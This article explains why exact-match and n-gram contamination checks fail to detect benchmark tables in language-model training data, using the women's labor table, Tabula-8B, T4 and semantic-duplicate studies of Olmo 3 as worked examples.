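# Why exact string matching and n-gram overlap miss data contamination in tabular benchmarks

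## Tables, benchmarks and contaminated test data

A tabular benchmark is a set of data tables, each with one column to predict, that researchers use to compare prediction methods. These methods now include large language models, which learn from text that their developers collect largely from the public web. Most benchmark tables are also on the public web, so a model may have trained on the test data, including the answers. This is called data contamination. Developers usually check for it by searching the training text for an exact copy of a test item or for a run of words that the two share (an n-gram). These searches were developed for prose. A table can be reworded, reordered and stripped of its column names and still reveal every answer, so a search for shared strings can find no match even when the training text contains the whole test.

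### Rows, columns and labels

Each row of such a table describes one case, such as a person or a day of trading, and each column holds one attribute. The column names and the type of value in each column make up the schema. One column is the target. Its true value in a row is that row's label, and the task is to predict the label from the row's other values. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) adds that the label should come from a finite set. A numeric target such as a price meets this condition once its range is divided into bins.

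A benchmark gathers many tables like this and sets a rule for which rows of each are used for testing. For example, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) collects 101 tables with numeric targets, splits each into five parts, and tests a method on each part after fitting it on the other four. The method receives the test rows without their labels. Its score measures predictive ability only if the method had no other access to those labels.

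Unlike the order of sentences in prose, the order of rows and columns in a table carries no meaning. A census extract is still the same dataset after its rows are shuffled or its age column is moved to the far right. A table with *n* rows and *d* columns has *n*! × *d*! equivalent arrangements, so a single row with fourteen columns has about 87 billion. People do sometimes put related columns side by side, and this seems to help a language model a little. When Gardner and colleagues shuffled the columns of 32 benchmark tables, their model's accuracy dropped slightly, though the confidence intervals overlapped throughout.

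### From a row to a question

A language model works on text, so researchers first write the row out as text, a step they call serialization. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, print an example from a benchmark table about 753 American women. Most tables circulate as CSV files, which are plain text with one line per row and commas between the values. In that format, six of the table's columns look like this:

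```
kids618,age,hushrs,city,nwifeinc,lfp
3,41,2450,1,77.0,0
```

The woman in this row is 41, lives in a city and has three children between 6 and 18. Her husband worked 2,450 hours in the year, and the household had $77,000 apart from her own earnings. The target is lfp, labor force participation, and the 0 means that she was not in the labor force. Serialized, without the label, the same row becomes:

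```
The kids618 is 3. The age is 41. The hushrs is 2450. The city is 1. The nwifeinc is 77.0.
```

This text goes inside a prompt. In the format of Gardner and colleagues, the prompt starts with the name of the target and the permitted labels (here 1 and 0), followed by the row, a request for the value of lfp, and the labels again. The model's prediction is the text it generates next, which counts as correct only if it matches the row's label exactly.

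The test is zero-shot if the prompt contains nothing else. In a few-shot test, the researcher first shows the model some other rows of the table with their labels filled in. Gorla and Puduppully use four such rows, and *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) uses twenty. These rows appear only in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) also calls its tests few-shot, but it fine-tunes the model on the labeled rows, which does change the parameters.

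*TabLLM* also includes the "The age is 41." pattern among the nine serializations it compares. *UniPredict* (Wang, Wang and Sun, 2023) would round the numbers to a fixed precision and write "age is 41, city is 1". Bordt and colleagues use the form "IF age = 41, city = 1 THEN lfp =". *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) puts each pair on its own line, as in "age: 41", and *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) joins such pairs with commas. One row therefore has half a dozen textual forms in ordinary use, even if nobody has altered the data. Gardner and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that the choice of form hardly affects accuracy.

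### Contamination and memorization

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark data or information that gives away the benchmark's answers. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as overlap between the training and test datasets. The wider definition also covers task leakage, in which the training data gives away answers without overlapping with the test data. For example, if each row of a table names a country and the target is its capital, an atlas in the training data gives away every answer, although it contains no row of the table.

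Memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training data word for word, is distinct from contamination in general. Bordt and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of contamination, where a dataset appears so often in the training data that the model can consistently generate it. For Silvestri and colleagues, memorization concerns what a model stores and can reproduce, often with privacy in mind, while contamination concerns whether a test score still measures generalization. A model might be unable to reproduce the row about the 41-year-old woman and still have learned enough from it to do better on that row.

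A model that recites long stretches of a table has almost certainly trained on it, but a failure to recite the table does not rule out training on it. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have memorized a table without their prompts revealing it.

### How public tables get into training data

Research on tabular data relies on shared repositories. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers take both the data and the instructions for using it from these repositories. Its main example is OpenML, a large public repository. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository are also common sources. Studies often reuse the same tables. One of the most familiar is Adult, a UCI table of census records used to predict whether a person earns more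 than $50,000 a year. *Elephants Never Forget* and *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* both use it, and *TabLLM* uses it under the name Income. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, is in the UCI repository and also ships with the statistics language R and the Python library scikit-learn.

Each copy of a table is a chance for it to enter a training corpus. Bordt and colleagues point out that most tables have a standard CSV file, which a web crawler can collect like any other text document. They add that the opening rows of popular tables often appear in Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with its output.

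Many of these copies are not identical. Lin, Alrashed and Noy (2024), in *Relationships are Complicated!*, classified how datasets on the web descend from one another. A replica has the same data and schema on a different site. A version differs a little in its data or schema, because someone has corrected errors or added observations. A subset keeps only some of the data, and a derivation transforms or combines earlier datasets. Even a revision they consider minor, such as converting a weather table from Fahrenheit to Celsius, can change every temperature in the file. They found that 20% of 2.7 million datasets had at least one such relation to another dataset. That figure may omit undocumented copies, because they worked from descriptions on web pages rather than the data.

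Benchmark builders also have to decide what to do with overlapping tables. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) draws on UCI, OpenML and Kaggle. It excludes duplicates and smaller subsets of larger tables, but deliberately keeps some tables that exist in several versions, for instance where different people extracted different features from the same source.

For *TabLib*, Eggert, Huo and colleagues (2023) extracted 627 million tables from GitHub and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They computed a content hash for each table, a short code that is identical for tables whose contents match byte for byte. Only about 201 million of the hashes were distinct. Popular data science projects account for some of the repetition, since many GitHub repositories carry the same data under different file names. The researchers also suspect GitHub's fork function,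 which copies a whole repository. The true amount of duplication must be higher, because a copy with one renamed column gets a new hash and is counted as a new table.

### T4, Tabula-8B and UniPredict

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have little to search. Much of the evidence on contaminated tables therefore comes from one project that did publish its data. Gardner and colleagues filtered TabLib into a training corpus called T4, The Tremendous TabLib Trawl. They read one table per content hash, then dropped tables that were not in English, had too few rows or contained program code, among other rules. The filtering removed about 98% of the tables and left about 4 million, with 2.1 billion rows or roughly 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Later searches found benchmark tables in T4.

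Tabula-8B is a tabular language model, meaning a language model with further training on serialized tables. It started from Llama 3-8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and was then trained on T4. Two details of this training affect what it means to find a benchmark table in T4.

Tabula-8B trained on about 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of T4. Its 40,000 training steps of roughly 600 rows each covered about 24 million rows, a little over 1% of the total. Finding a benchmark table in T4 therefore does not establish that Tabula-8B trained on it, although a table with several near-copies in the corpus was more likely to be used. Llama 3, the base model, may also have trained on benchmark tables, but nobody outside Meta can check because its more than 15 trillion training tokens came from undisclosed sources.

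A program also chose the prediction targets, since nobody could pick them by hand for 4 million tables. It discarded unsuitable columns and chose one of the rest at random. A benchmark table could therefore enter training with a different target from the one the benchmark uses, and its benchmark label would then be one more input value. The label is in the training text either way, but training rewarded the model only for predicting the chosen target.

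Gardner and colleagues tested Tabula-8B on 329 tables from five benchmarks. Of these, 169 came from UniPredict, the name of both a model and its collection of tables. Wang and colleagues took the tables from Kaggle's classification category, kept those with usable descriptions, and capped each at 7,500 rows. They trained their model on part of every table and tested it on the rest, whereas Gardner and colleagues used the tables only for testing. Some of the tables, such as those of stock prices, are still growing on Kaggle, so copies downloaded on different dates are different files.

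Gorla and Puduppully later re-examined Tabula-8B on 165 of the UniPredict tables. The target has two possible values in 64 of them and is a category in 55. The other 46 have a numeric target, which the benchmark splits at its quartiles, so the model chooses among four ranges that each contain about a quarter of the values.

Raw accuracy is a poor guide to results on such a mixture. On a table about strokes Tabula-8B was right for 94.9% of the test rows, which sounds excellent until one learns that always giving the commonest label is also right for 94.9%. That figure is the majority-class baseline, and the difference is the lift:

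lift = accuracy of the model − accuracy of always guessing the commonest label

On the stroke table, the model's accuracy equaled the baseline, so its lift was zero. On a table of Uber trips, the model reached 84.5% against a baseline of 93.2%, a lift of −8.7 percentage points. Across all 165 tables, the average accuracy was 63.4% and the average lift was just under 15 points. Gorla and Puduppully checked five other papers on language models for tables, and none reported the baseline.

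Lift subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but it doesn't correct for a model having trained on the answers. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on the women's labor table, a lift of 42.8 points, and could have done so either by working out the labels or by having trained on them. Finding out which happened requires checking the training data.

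## How exact-match and n-gram checks decide that a test item was seen

Most checks for contaminated test data first normalize the test item and the training text, for instance by lowercasing everything and deleting punctuation. They then cut the item into overlapping windows of fixed length, look up each window in the training text, and flag the item if enough windows appear there. Developers disagree about how long a window should be and how many matches are enough.

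### Hashes of whole files and rows

The simplest check treats the whole item as a single window. Comparing every item directly with every document would be slow, so the program computes a hash of each and compares the hashes. Different files practically never share a hash, so there are almost no false alarms. But changing one character produces an unrelated hash, so the check can't tell a near-copy from a random file.

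Eggert and colleagues computed TabLib's content hash by parsing each file into a table, writing the table in Arrow, a standard binary format, and applying SHA-256 to the resulting bytes. Parsing removes some superficial differences, so two copies can get the same hash even if one file separates its values with commas and the other with tabs. The bytes still preserve column names and the order of rows and columns, so renaming a column or re-sorting the table changes the hash.

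Hashing each row separately would find a test row inside a larger or re-sorted table, but only if every value had the same spelling and position in the row.

### Windows of words and characters

Comparing shorter windows of text can reveal an item, or part of one, inside a longer document. For its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI reported the percentage of a test set's 8-grams that also occurred in the training text, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024).

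For GPT-3, OpenAI moved to 13-grams and used them to clean the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) defines a word here as a lowercase string between whitespace, without punctuation. Wherever 13 such words in a row also occurred in a test, OpenAI deleted them along with a 200-character window around them. It then discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters and dropped any document that had broken into more than ten pieces. An earlier version dropped a document after one match, which removed too many books, because a single line quoted on Wikipedia could get the whole book removed. OpenAI also ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

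A bug made this filter fail on long documents, and retraining the model was too expensive. OpenAI therefore relied on a second check, which measured the overlap that remained. The window was normally 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the test's items. A single match marked an item as "dirty". OpenAI then compared the model's score on the clean items with its score on all of them.

When words are split at spaces, how much of a table a 13-gram covers depends on the table's format. The CSV line `3,41,2450,1,77.0,0` from the women's labor table contains no spaces, so it is one word, and a 13-gram covers 13 consecutive rows. In the serialized form ("The age is 41."), each column takes up four words, so a 13-gram covers little more than three columns.

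According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI matched characters instead of words for GPT-4. It removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character substrings from each test item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them occurred in a training example. For items under 50 characters, it used the whole item. The check covered only the question or context, not the answer.

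Other rules look at how much of the item matches. The usual measure is the overlap:

η = number of the item's windows found in the training text ÷ number of windows in the item

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for very large text collections, applies this formula to 50-character windows, starting a new window at each word. It classes an item as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if η is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if η is 80% or more. The formula also helps estimate how often GPT-4's rule catches an item. If a share η of all possible windows occurs in a training example, three random draws find at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − η)³. The rule therefore catches an item about 88% of the time if half its windows are in the training data, but only about 27% of the time if a tenth are.

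Many short matches can add up to a high overlap even if each is a common phrase. The Longest-Match rule, which the 2024 survey also covers, avoids this by counting only the tokens in the longest matching span.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) describes a more recent pipeline that combines several of these ideas to check training data for a cybersecurity chat model at Cisco. The first stage searched for verbatim copies. The second slid an 8-gram window over each test item and flagged the item if over 50% of its tokens matched a training passage. The third searched by meaning. The 8-gram stage flagged a question about whether a certain Liebherr crane could lift Mount Everest, because the training data contained the same question about Mount Emei. The two questions share eight of their nine words. The answer to both is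 no, so this flag was arguably deserved.

### A worked example

Suppose a test contains this question:

> A train leaves Lyon at nine and reaches Paris, 465 kilometers away, at eleven. What was its average speed?

The question has 19 words, which make seven 13-word windows. Without spaces and symbols, it has 84 characters, which make 35 windows of 50 characters. The table shows how four rules would treat the question if the training data contained various versions of it. For simplicity, the 20% and 80% cutoffs apply to the 13-word windows, and each word counts as one token.

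| Version in the training data | 13-word windows found | GPT-3 rule | 20% and 80% cutoffs | 8-gram rule (over 50% of tokens) | GPT-4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text without commas, split over three lines | 7 of 7 | dirty | dirty | flagged | match |
| Same first sentence, then "How long did the journey take?" | 2 of 7 | dirty | suspicious | flagged (14 of 19) | match in about 75% of draws |
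| "9" instead of "nine" | 1 of 7 | dirty | clean | flagged (13 of 19) | match in about 75% of draws |
| "9" instead of "nine" and "11" instead of "eleven" | 0 of 7 | clean | clean | not flagged | no match |

The checks work well on the first version, which is the kind of copy they were designed to detect. The rules give different results for the third, although any reader would recognize it as a copy. All of them miss the fourth because of just two changed words.

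The second version is closer to a false alarm because it doesn't mention average speed. GPT-3's developers found the same problem in DROP, a reading test in which the model answers questions about a passage. More than 90% of its items were dirty, but every matching training document contained only the passage, which the model receives during the test anyway.

### What the checks take for granted

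Every window rule assumes that a copy keeps the order of the original. This is reasonable for a paragraph but not for a table.

The rules also depend on a copy keeping the original wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that tolerates small differences, lists 36 contaminated test items that an exact search had missed. One is from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects: "What do you call three consecutive strikes in bowling?" The training text had "we" instead of "you". That leaves six matching words in a row, too few even for an 8-gram. GPT-4's rule would also miss it, because the question has only 45 letters and the rule would search for them all as one string. Renaming a table's columns changes its wording in the same way.

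An item must also be long enough to be distinctive. Without its label and punctuation, the row from the labor table becomes 34124501770, and a string of 11 digits could appear by chance in some other table. Longer items can also match falsely if they follow a template. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows two different algebra questions that trigger a match because both end with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

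Someone also has to have the training data. Developers can search their own, but outsiders usually can't.

Finally, the checks search only for the test item itself, but other text can also reveal the answer. An MMLU question asks which meat is in a Reuben sandwich, and Yang and colleagues found a training passage that lists the sandwich's ingredients, including corned beef. Anyone who has read that passage can answer the question, however it is worded. GPT-4's rule has a related gap. It doesn't cover answers, so it treats a training document that contains only the question the same as one that also contains the answer.

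### Why developers still use them

Yang and colleagues attribute the popularity of n-gram checks to their simplicity and speed. Searching by meaning takes much more computation. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs just to convert 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). That text was only 1% of the pretraining data of the model they studied.

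String checks also rarely match unrelated prose by chance, since two people seldom write the same 13 words in a row. False alarms mostly come from shared text, such as quotations and answer formats. How common they are depends on the test. Yang and colleagues tried a 10-gram check on pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects, where some pairs were exact copies and 100 were random. If the check caught all the copies, the scores they report imply no false alarms in sociology, 16 in abstract algebra and 45 in US history. The history figure is probably high because several questions quote the same document.

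Spiesberger and colleagues compared the contamination checks that developers disclosed for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares strings, using n-grams of 10 to 20 words or tokens, though Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 without explaining how it worked. Newer releases either referred to older ones or didn't discuss contamination checks.

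Results from these checks have often been reassuring. OpenAI concluded for both GPT-3 and GPT-4 that contamination had little effect on scores. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, OpenAI flagged 39% of the questions, and excluding them raised the score of GPT-4 without image input from 161 to 167. Comparing scores with and without flagged items is informative only if the items that pass the check are clean.

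### Rephrased test items

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that these checks can fail badly. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword test questions without changing their meaning. In one math problem, for example, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". They ran an n-gram check on each new version and asked for another if the check still found a match. They also reformatted large numbers, for instance by replacing commas with spaces, because long numbers tend to cause matches. Then they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on the reworded questions.

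The version with 13 billion parameters went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, about the level of GPT-4 at the time, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on the math test GSM-8K. A related model for code went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a test of Python programming where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored 80.9% on the original English MMLU questions after training on Chinese translations of the questions and options.

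The 10-gram check found none of the rephrased or translated MMLU items, partly because the researchers had used such a check to decide which versions to keep. They also trained the MMLU models on 16 passes through the rephrased test, far more exposure than an accidental copy would give. The experiment shows that a model can learn a test from text that n-gram checks miss, but it did not measure how often this happens by accident.

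The researchers searched real training sets and found rephrased test problems that nobody had put there to evade a check. A sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, contained rephrased versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's problems. CodeAlpaca, a training set that an OpenAI model had generated, contained rephrased versions of 12.8%.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues carried out a larger search in 2026, using Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough for a model to solve the test item. This definition includes more than paraphrases. For example, one test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch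 of a list of numbers, which the same algorithm solves.

They searched all the model's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test item, they retrieved the texts with the most similar embeddings, and one of Google's Gemini models judged up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets. A stronger Gemini model then reviewed the pairs the first one flagged. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

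With hundreds of candidates per item, even a small error rate could produce a false duplicate for nearly every item. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. That rate is too low to explain the MBPP result, where about 40% of the close matches were duplicates. The definition of a duplicate matters more. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different and shared only an algorithm. Some people would call learning from such pairs learning to program. Still, 19% of the MBPP pairs were plain paraphrases in the same language.

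String checks caught hardly any of these duplicates, paraphrases included:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4, 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3, full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined, including others | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates may make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and might have removed the easiest cases. Even after this filtering, the data for the final training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers reported a score. They have since fixed this.

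To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. The largest gain was on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, for which they made duplicates by generating new stories from the logic behind the original ones. Accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66.0% to as much as 87.9%, and the other half improved by the same amount. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates made little difference. Part of the gain probably came from the worked solutions in the training data, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written, since solutions from a weaker model led to a smaller improvement.

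The other two tests gave mixed results. On MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the half they came from and by 7.2 points on the other half. On ZebraLogic, they barely raised accuracy, and one heavily altered version lowered it by more than 8 points.

Another experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. The researchers therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than they did after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The duplication rate was also taken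 from MBPP, since the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data.

Duplicates of some MuSR items raised the score on the other items just as much, so comparing flagged items with clean ones would have shown no difference, even with a perfect check. If these gains carry over to other tests, they undermine the same comparison that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

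## What happens to a match when a table is reordered, renamed or reformatted

Gorla and Puduppully give four reasons why exact matching and n-gram overlap are not enough to find tables in training data. The first is permutation invariance, because an exact match fails when the same dataset appears with its rows and columns shuffled. The second is that column names often differ between copies. For example, kids618 in the women's labor table is k618 in a copy they found in T4. The third is that popular tables have many copies with slightly different schemas, so a single test record may appear in dozens of training tables. The fourth is task leakage, where there is no copy to find.

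They use individual cases to argue that all four problems exist, but they did not measure how often each one occurs or how many copies an n-gram filter misses. An n-gram filter can also catch copies that an exact match misses, because it needs only part of a row to stay unchanged. But for any given row, it is easy to count the n-grams that survive each change.

### Shuffled rows

Shuffling the rows does not affect a check that processes one serialized row at a time, because every n-gram window lies inside a row. It matters when the window is longer than a row, as often happens in CSV files.

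Iris has five columns and 150 rows. Its first row, `5.1,3.5,1.4,0.2,setosa`, has 14 letters and digits once punctuation is removed, so a 50-character window covers parts of at least four such rows. A 13-word window covers parts of at least three rows if the check splits text at commas, and 13 whole rows if it splits only at spaces. After a random shuffle, the expected number of places where three originally consecutive rows are still together and in order is about 0.007. These checks will therefore almost always miss a shuffled copy of Iris, even though the contents of each row are unchanged.

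GPT-4's rule searches for a short test item as a whole, so row order doesn't matter when the item is a single Iris row. But without its label, that row is just eight digits, which could match a phone number.

Gardner and colleagues shuffled the rows of their training tables and removed repeated rows. They suggest this may guard against memorization, because the model is unlikely to see a test table in its original order. This may well keep a model from learning to reproduce a file in order, but the model can still learn individual rows, which still contain their labels.

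### Shuffled columns

In the "The age is 41." format, each cell takes up four words. A 13-word window that starts at "The" covers three whole cells and the "The" of the next one. A window that starts anywhere else includes a column name or value from a fourth cell. So, leaving aside coincidences, a window can still match after the columns are reordered only if at least three neighboring columns stay together in the same order.

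A table with *d* columns has *d* − 2 runs of three neighboring columns. Suppose somebody shuffles the columns at random, so that all *d*! orders are equally likely. To count the orders that preserve a particular run, treat its three columns as a single block. That leaves *d* − 2 things to arrange, the block and the other *d* − 3 columns, and there are (*d* − 2)! ways to do it. The run therefore survives with a probability of (*d* − 2)! ÷ *d*!, which equals 1 ÷ (*d*(*d* − 1)). Adding up this probability over all the runs gives:

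expected number of surviving runs = (*d* − 2) ÷ (*d*(*d* − 1))

Expected values add even when the runs overlap, so for ten columns the expected number of surviving runs is 8 ÷ 90, or about 0.09. The chance that at least one run survives can't be higher than that, so at least 91% of random shuffles leave no 13-word match. The formula slightly overstates the check's chance of finding a match, since a run at the end of a row has only 12 words. Adding rows doesn't improve that chance, because every row has the same column order and a run that breaks in one row breaks in all of them.

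Shorter windows are more likely to match after columns are shuffled. An 8-word match needs only two neighboring columns to stay together, and the expected number of pairs that survive a random shuffle is (*d* − 1) ÷ *d*, or 0.9 for ten columns. About 60% of shuffles preserve at least one pair. However, the 8-gram rule of Weerawardhena and colleagues also requires more than half of the item's tokens to match, and a single pair makes up only about a fifth of a ten-column row.

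People who republish a table are more likely to move the target column to one end or sort the columns by name than to shuffle them at random, which they rarely do. Moving the target leaves most runs intact, but sorting by name can break as many runs as a random shuffle.

### Renamed columns and rewritten values

Row 728 of the women's labor table, which describes the 41-year-old woman from the earlier example, shows how other changes compare. The benchmark's version has 22 input columns. The first is a row number with the automatic name "Unnamed: 0", which makes its cell five words long. The other 21 cells have four words each, so the row has 89 words, or 77 windows of 13 words. Without spaces and symbols, it has 295 characters, or 246 windows of 50 characters.

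The next table shows, one change at a time, how much still matches the original. The third column gives the number of words in matching runs of at least eight words.

| Change to row 728 | 13-word windows left (of 77) | Words in 8-word matches (of 89) | 50-character windows left (of 246) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other rows shuffled around it | 77 | 89 | 246 |
| City column dropped | 62 | 86 | 190 |
| kids5, kids618 and nwifeinc renamed k5, k618 and inc | 51 | 83 | 154 |
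| 0.0, 14.0 and 77.0 written as 0, 14 and 77 | 39 | 82 | 111 |
| Columns sorted alphabetically | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Row written as "age is 41, educ is 12" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The n-gram rules usually still flag the row after any of the first four changes, because a wide row has so many windows that a small edit can't break them all. GPT-3's rule needs one 13-word match and the 8-gram rule needs 45 words, so both flag the row every time. GPT-4's three random draws would find a match about 83% of the time after the change to the decimals, and more often after the others.

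Renaming a column breaks every window that contains its name, which is 13 windows for a column in the middle of the row. Breaking all 77 would take seven well-placed changes, roughly one in every three columns. Matches in narrow tables break much more easily. The four measurements in an Iris row make 16 words and only four windows, and renaming either of the two middle columns breaks all four. Such naming differences are common. The first column is "Sepal.Length" in R and "sepal length (cm)" in scikit-learn. In a CSV file, the names appear only in the header, so renaming a column doesn't affect the windows in the data rows.

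A check based on column names can be more fragile than an n-gram check. Gardner and colleagues searched T4 for training tables that contained every column name of a benchmark table. Renaming one column hides a copy from that search, even if a hundred others still match. The researchers chose column names partly because they were more worried about a model learning a dataset's features and distribution than its individual rows.

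Column names seem to affect the model less than they affect such a check. In another experiment, Gardner and colleagues replaced the column names in the UniPredict tables with X1, X2 and so on, and the target's name with Y. When the prompt contained 16 labeled rows, keeping the original names raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With 32 rows, the names made practically no difference. The values alone can therefore support a prediction, but because the experiment changed the test tables rather than the training data, it does not show how well a model recalls a row it learned under other names.

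Rounding disrupts matching more when a row consists mainly of long decimals. One Bitcoin test row in Gorla and Puduppully's paper has an opening price of 8674.072265625. Its high, low and adjusted closing prices are just as precise, and the row also has a date and a trading volume. Serialized, it has 25 words and 13 windows. If a website rounds the four prices to the nearest cent, the longest run of matching words falls to seven, so none of the 13 windows match. The longest matching run of characters is 32. Every rule in the table would miss the rounded copy.

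Recoding has the same effect on a window as renaming. If one file has TRUE and another has "yes", no window that contains the value will match. The researcher removes the label before searching for the test row, so recoding the label affects only checks that include the answer.

Changing the serialization breaks every window without changing the data. In the last line of the table, Wang and colleagues' format leaves out the word "The", and the longest run of matching words is four. Developers can avoid this problem in their own serialized training data by first writing the test rows in the same format, but this doesn't work for ordinary web text, where the same row might appear as a CSV line, an HTML table or a sentence.

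### The women's labor table in T4

Copies on the web often differ in several of these ways at once. *Shape-Agnostic Table Overlap Discovery* (2026) gives an example of two Olympic medal tables whose overlap is hard even for a person to see, because their rows and columns are in different orders, some entries are inconsistent and column headers are missing. Such a copy of the women's labor table turned up in a training corpus.

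Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 test rows in T4, each with its label. They print the row number, three values and the label for row 728, and similar details for the first 20 rows. All the values match, but the column names differ. The benchmark's kids5, kids618 and nwifeinc are k5, k618 and inc in T4. The benchmark writes the label as 1 or 0, and the T4 copy writes it as yes or no.

They say this search was for records with the distinctive names kids5, hushrs and nwifeinc. The copy they print contains neither kids5 nor nwifeinc, so a search for either name alone would not have found it.

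The two versions correspond to datasets in different R packages. R Documentation's *U.S. Women's Labor Force Participation* describes Mroz87, a 22-column table from the package sampleSelection. Apart from an added row number, the benchmark has the same column names in the same order. R Documentation's *U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation* describes an eight-column table from the package carData, whose names and labels match those of the T4 copy. Its columns include the two child counts, the woman's age, whether she and her husband went to college, the other household income and an estimate of her wage that Mroz87 lacks.

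Assuming that the T4 copy has carData's columns in carData's order, the two rows look like this when serialized, with x for the estimated wage and dots for most of the benchmark's other columns:

A benchmark may present a table row as sentences, such as "The kids5 is 0. The kids618 is 3. The age is 41." If the training data contains the same row as comma-separated values, those three fields become "0,3,41", and a search for the benchmark's wording won't find them. Smaller changes can also prevent a match. Moving the age column breaks every n-gram that spans age and a former neighbor, and renaming "kids618" breaks every n-gram that contains the name. Number formatting matters too, since "The nwifeinc is 77.0" doesn't exactly match "The nwifeinc is 77", though the value is the same.

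T4 copy:
The Unnamed: 0 is 728. The lfp is no. The k5 is 0. The k618 is 3. The age is 41. The wc is no. The hc is yes. The lwg is x. The inc is 77.0.
```

The longest run of words the pair shares is "is 3. The age is 41. The", which is seven words, one too few for an 8-gram. The longest run of characters they share is 19. The next table shows the rules applied to this pair, and then to the same pair with the benchmark's column names restored in the T4 copy.

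| Rule | What it needs | T4 copy | T4 copy with the benchmark's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | one 13-word window | 0 of 77, no match | 1 of 77, match |
| 8-gram rule | more than half of 89 words | 0 words, no match | 13 words, no match |
| GPT-4 | one 50-character window | longest run 19, no match | longest run 37, no match |
| 20% and 80% cutoffs | 20% of 50-character windows | 0%, clean | 0%, clean |

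All the rules miss the copy as it stands. The filter in *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on generating textbooks as training data, would miss it too, because it also checks for a shared 13-gram.

The right-hand column shows which changes matter. The columns for young children, older children and age are next to each other in both versions. With the original names, those three cells and the following "The" would make exactly one 13-word match, so the copy escapes GPT-3's rule only because the two child counts were renamed. The other rules would miss the copy even with the original names, because it lacks 15 of the benchmark's columns and the remaining runs of matching words are too short.

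The text around a table might still reveal it, for instance if a web page repeats the benchmark's description, but not reliably. Eggert and colleagues found that some copies of identical tables in TabLib had the same surrounding information, while others had different information each time.

### What this copy says about the score

Gorla and Puduppully conclude that Tabula-8B saw every test row and its label during training, so its 99.6% accuracy can't count as evidence of generalization. Their search does not establish that the model saw every row and label, because it trained on less than a tenth of T4. They also did not test whether a model that had learned "lfp is no" would use it to answer 0, though that seems an easy step.

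The high score could also be unrelated to the training data, because the prompt includes the number of hours each woman worked, which may reveal the label. According to the R documentation for Mroz87, the first 428 women in the table worked for pay in 1975 and the other 325 did not. The benchmark's majority-class baseline is 56.8%, which equals 428 divided by 753. This suggests that the label is 1 for exactly the women who worked. Row 728, for example, lists 0 hours and a wage of 0.0. If so, a model could get every label right by checking whether the hours are above zero.

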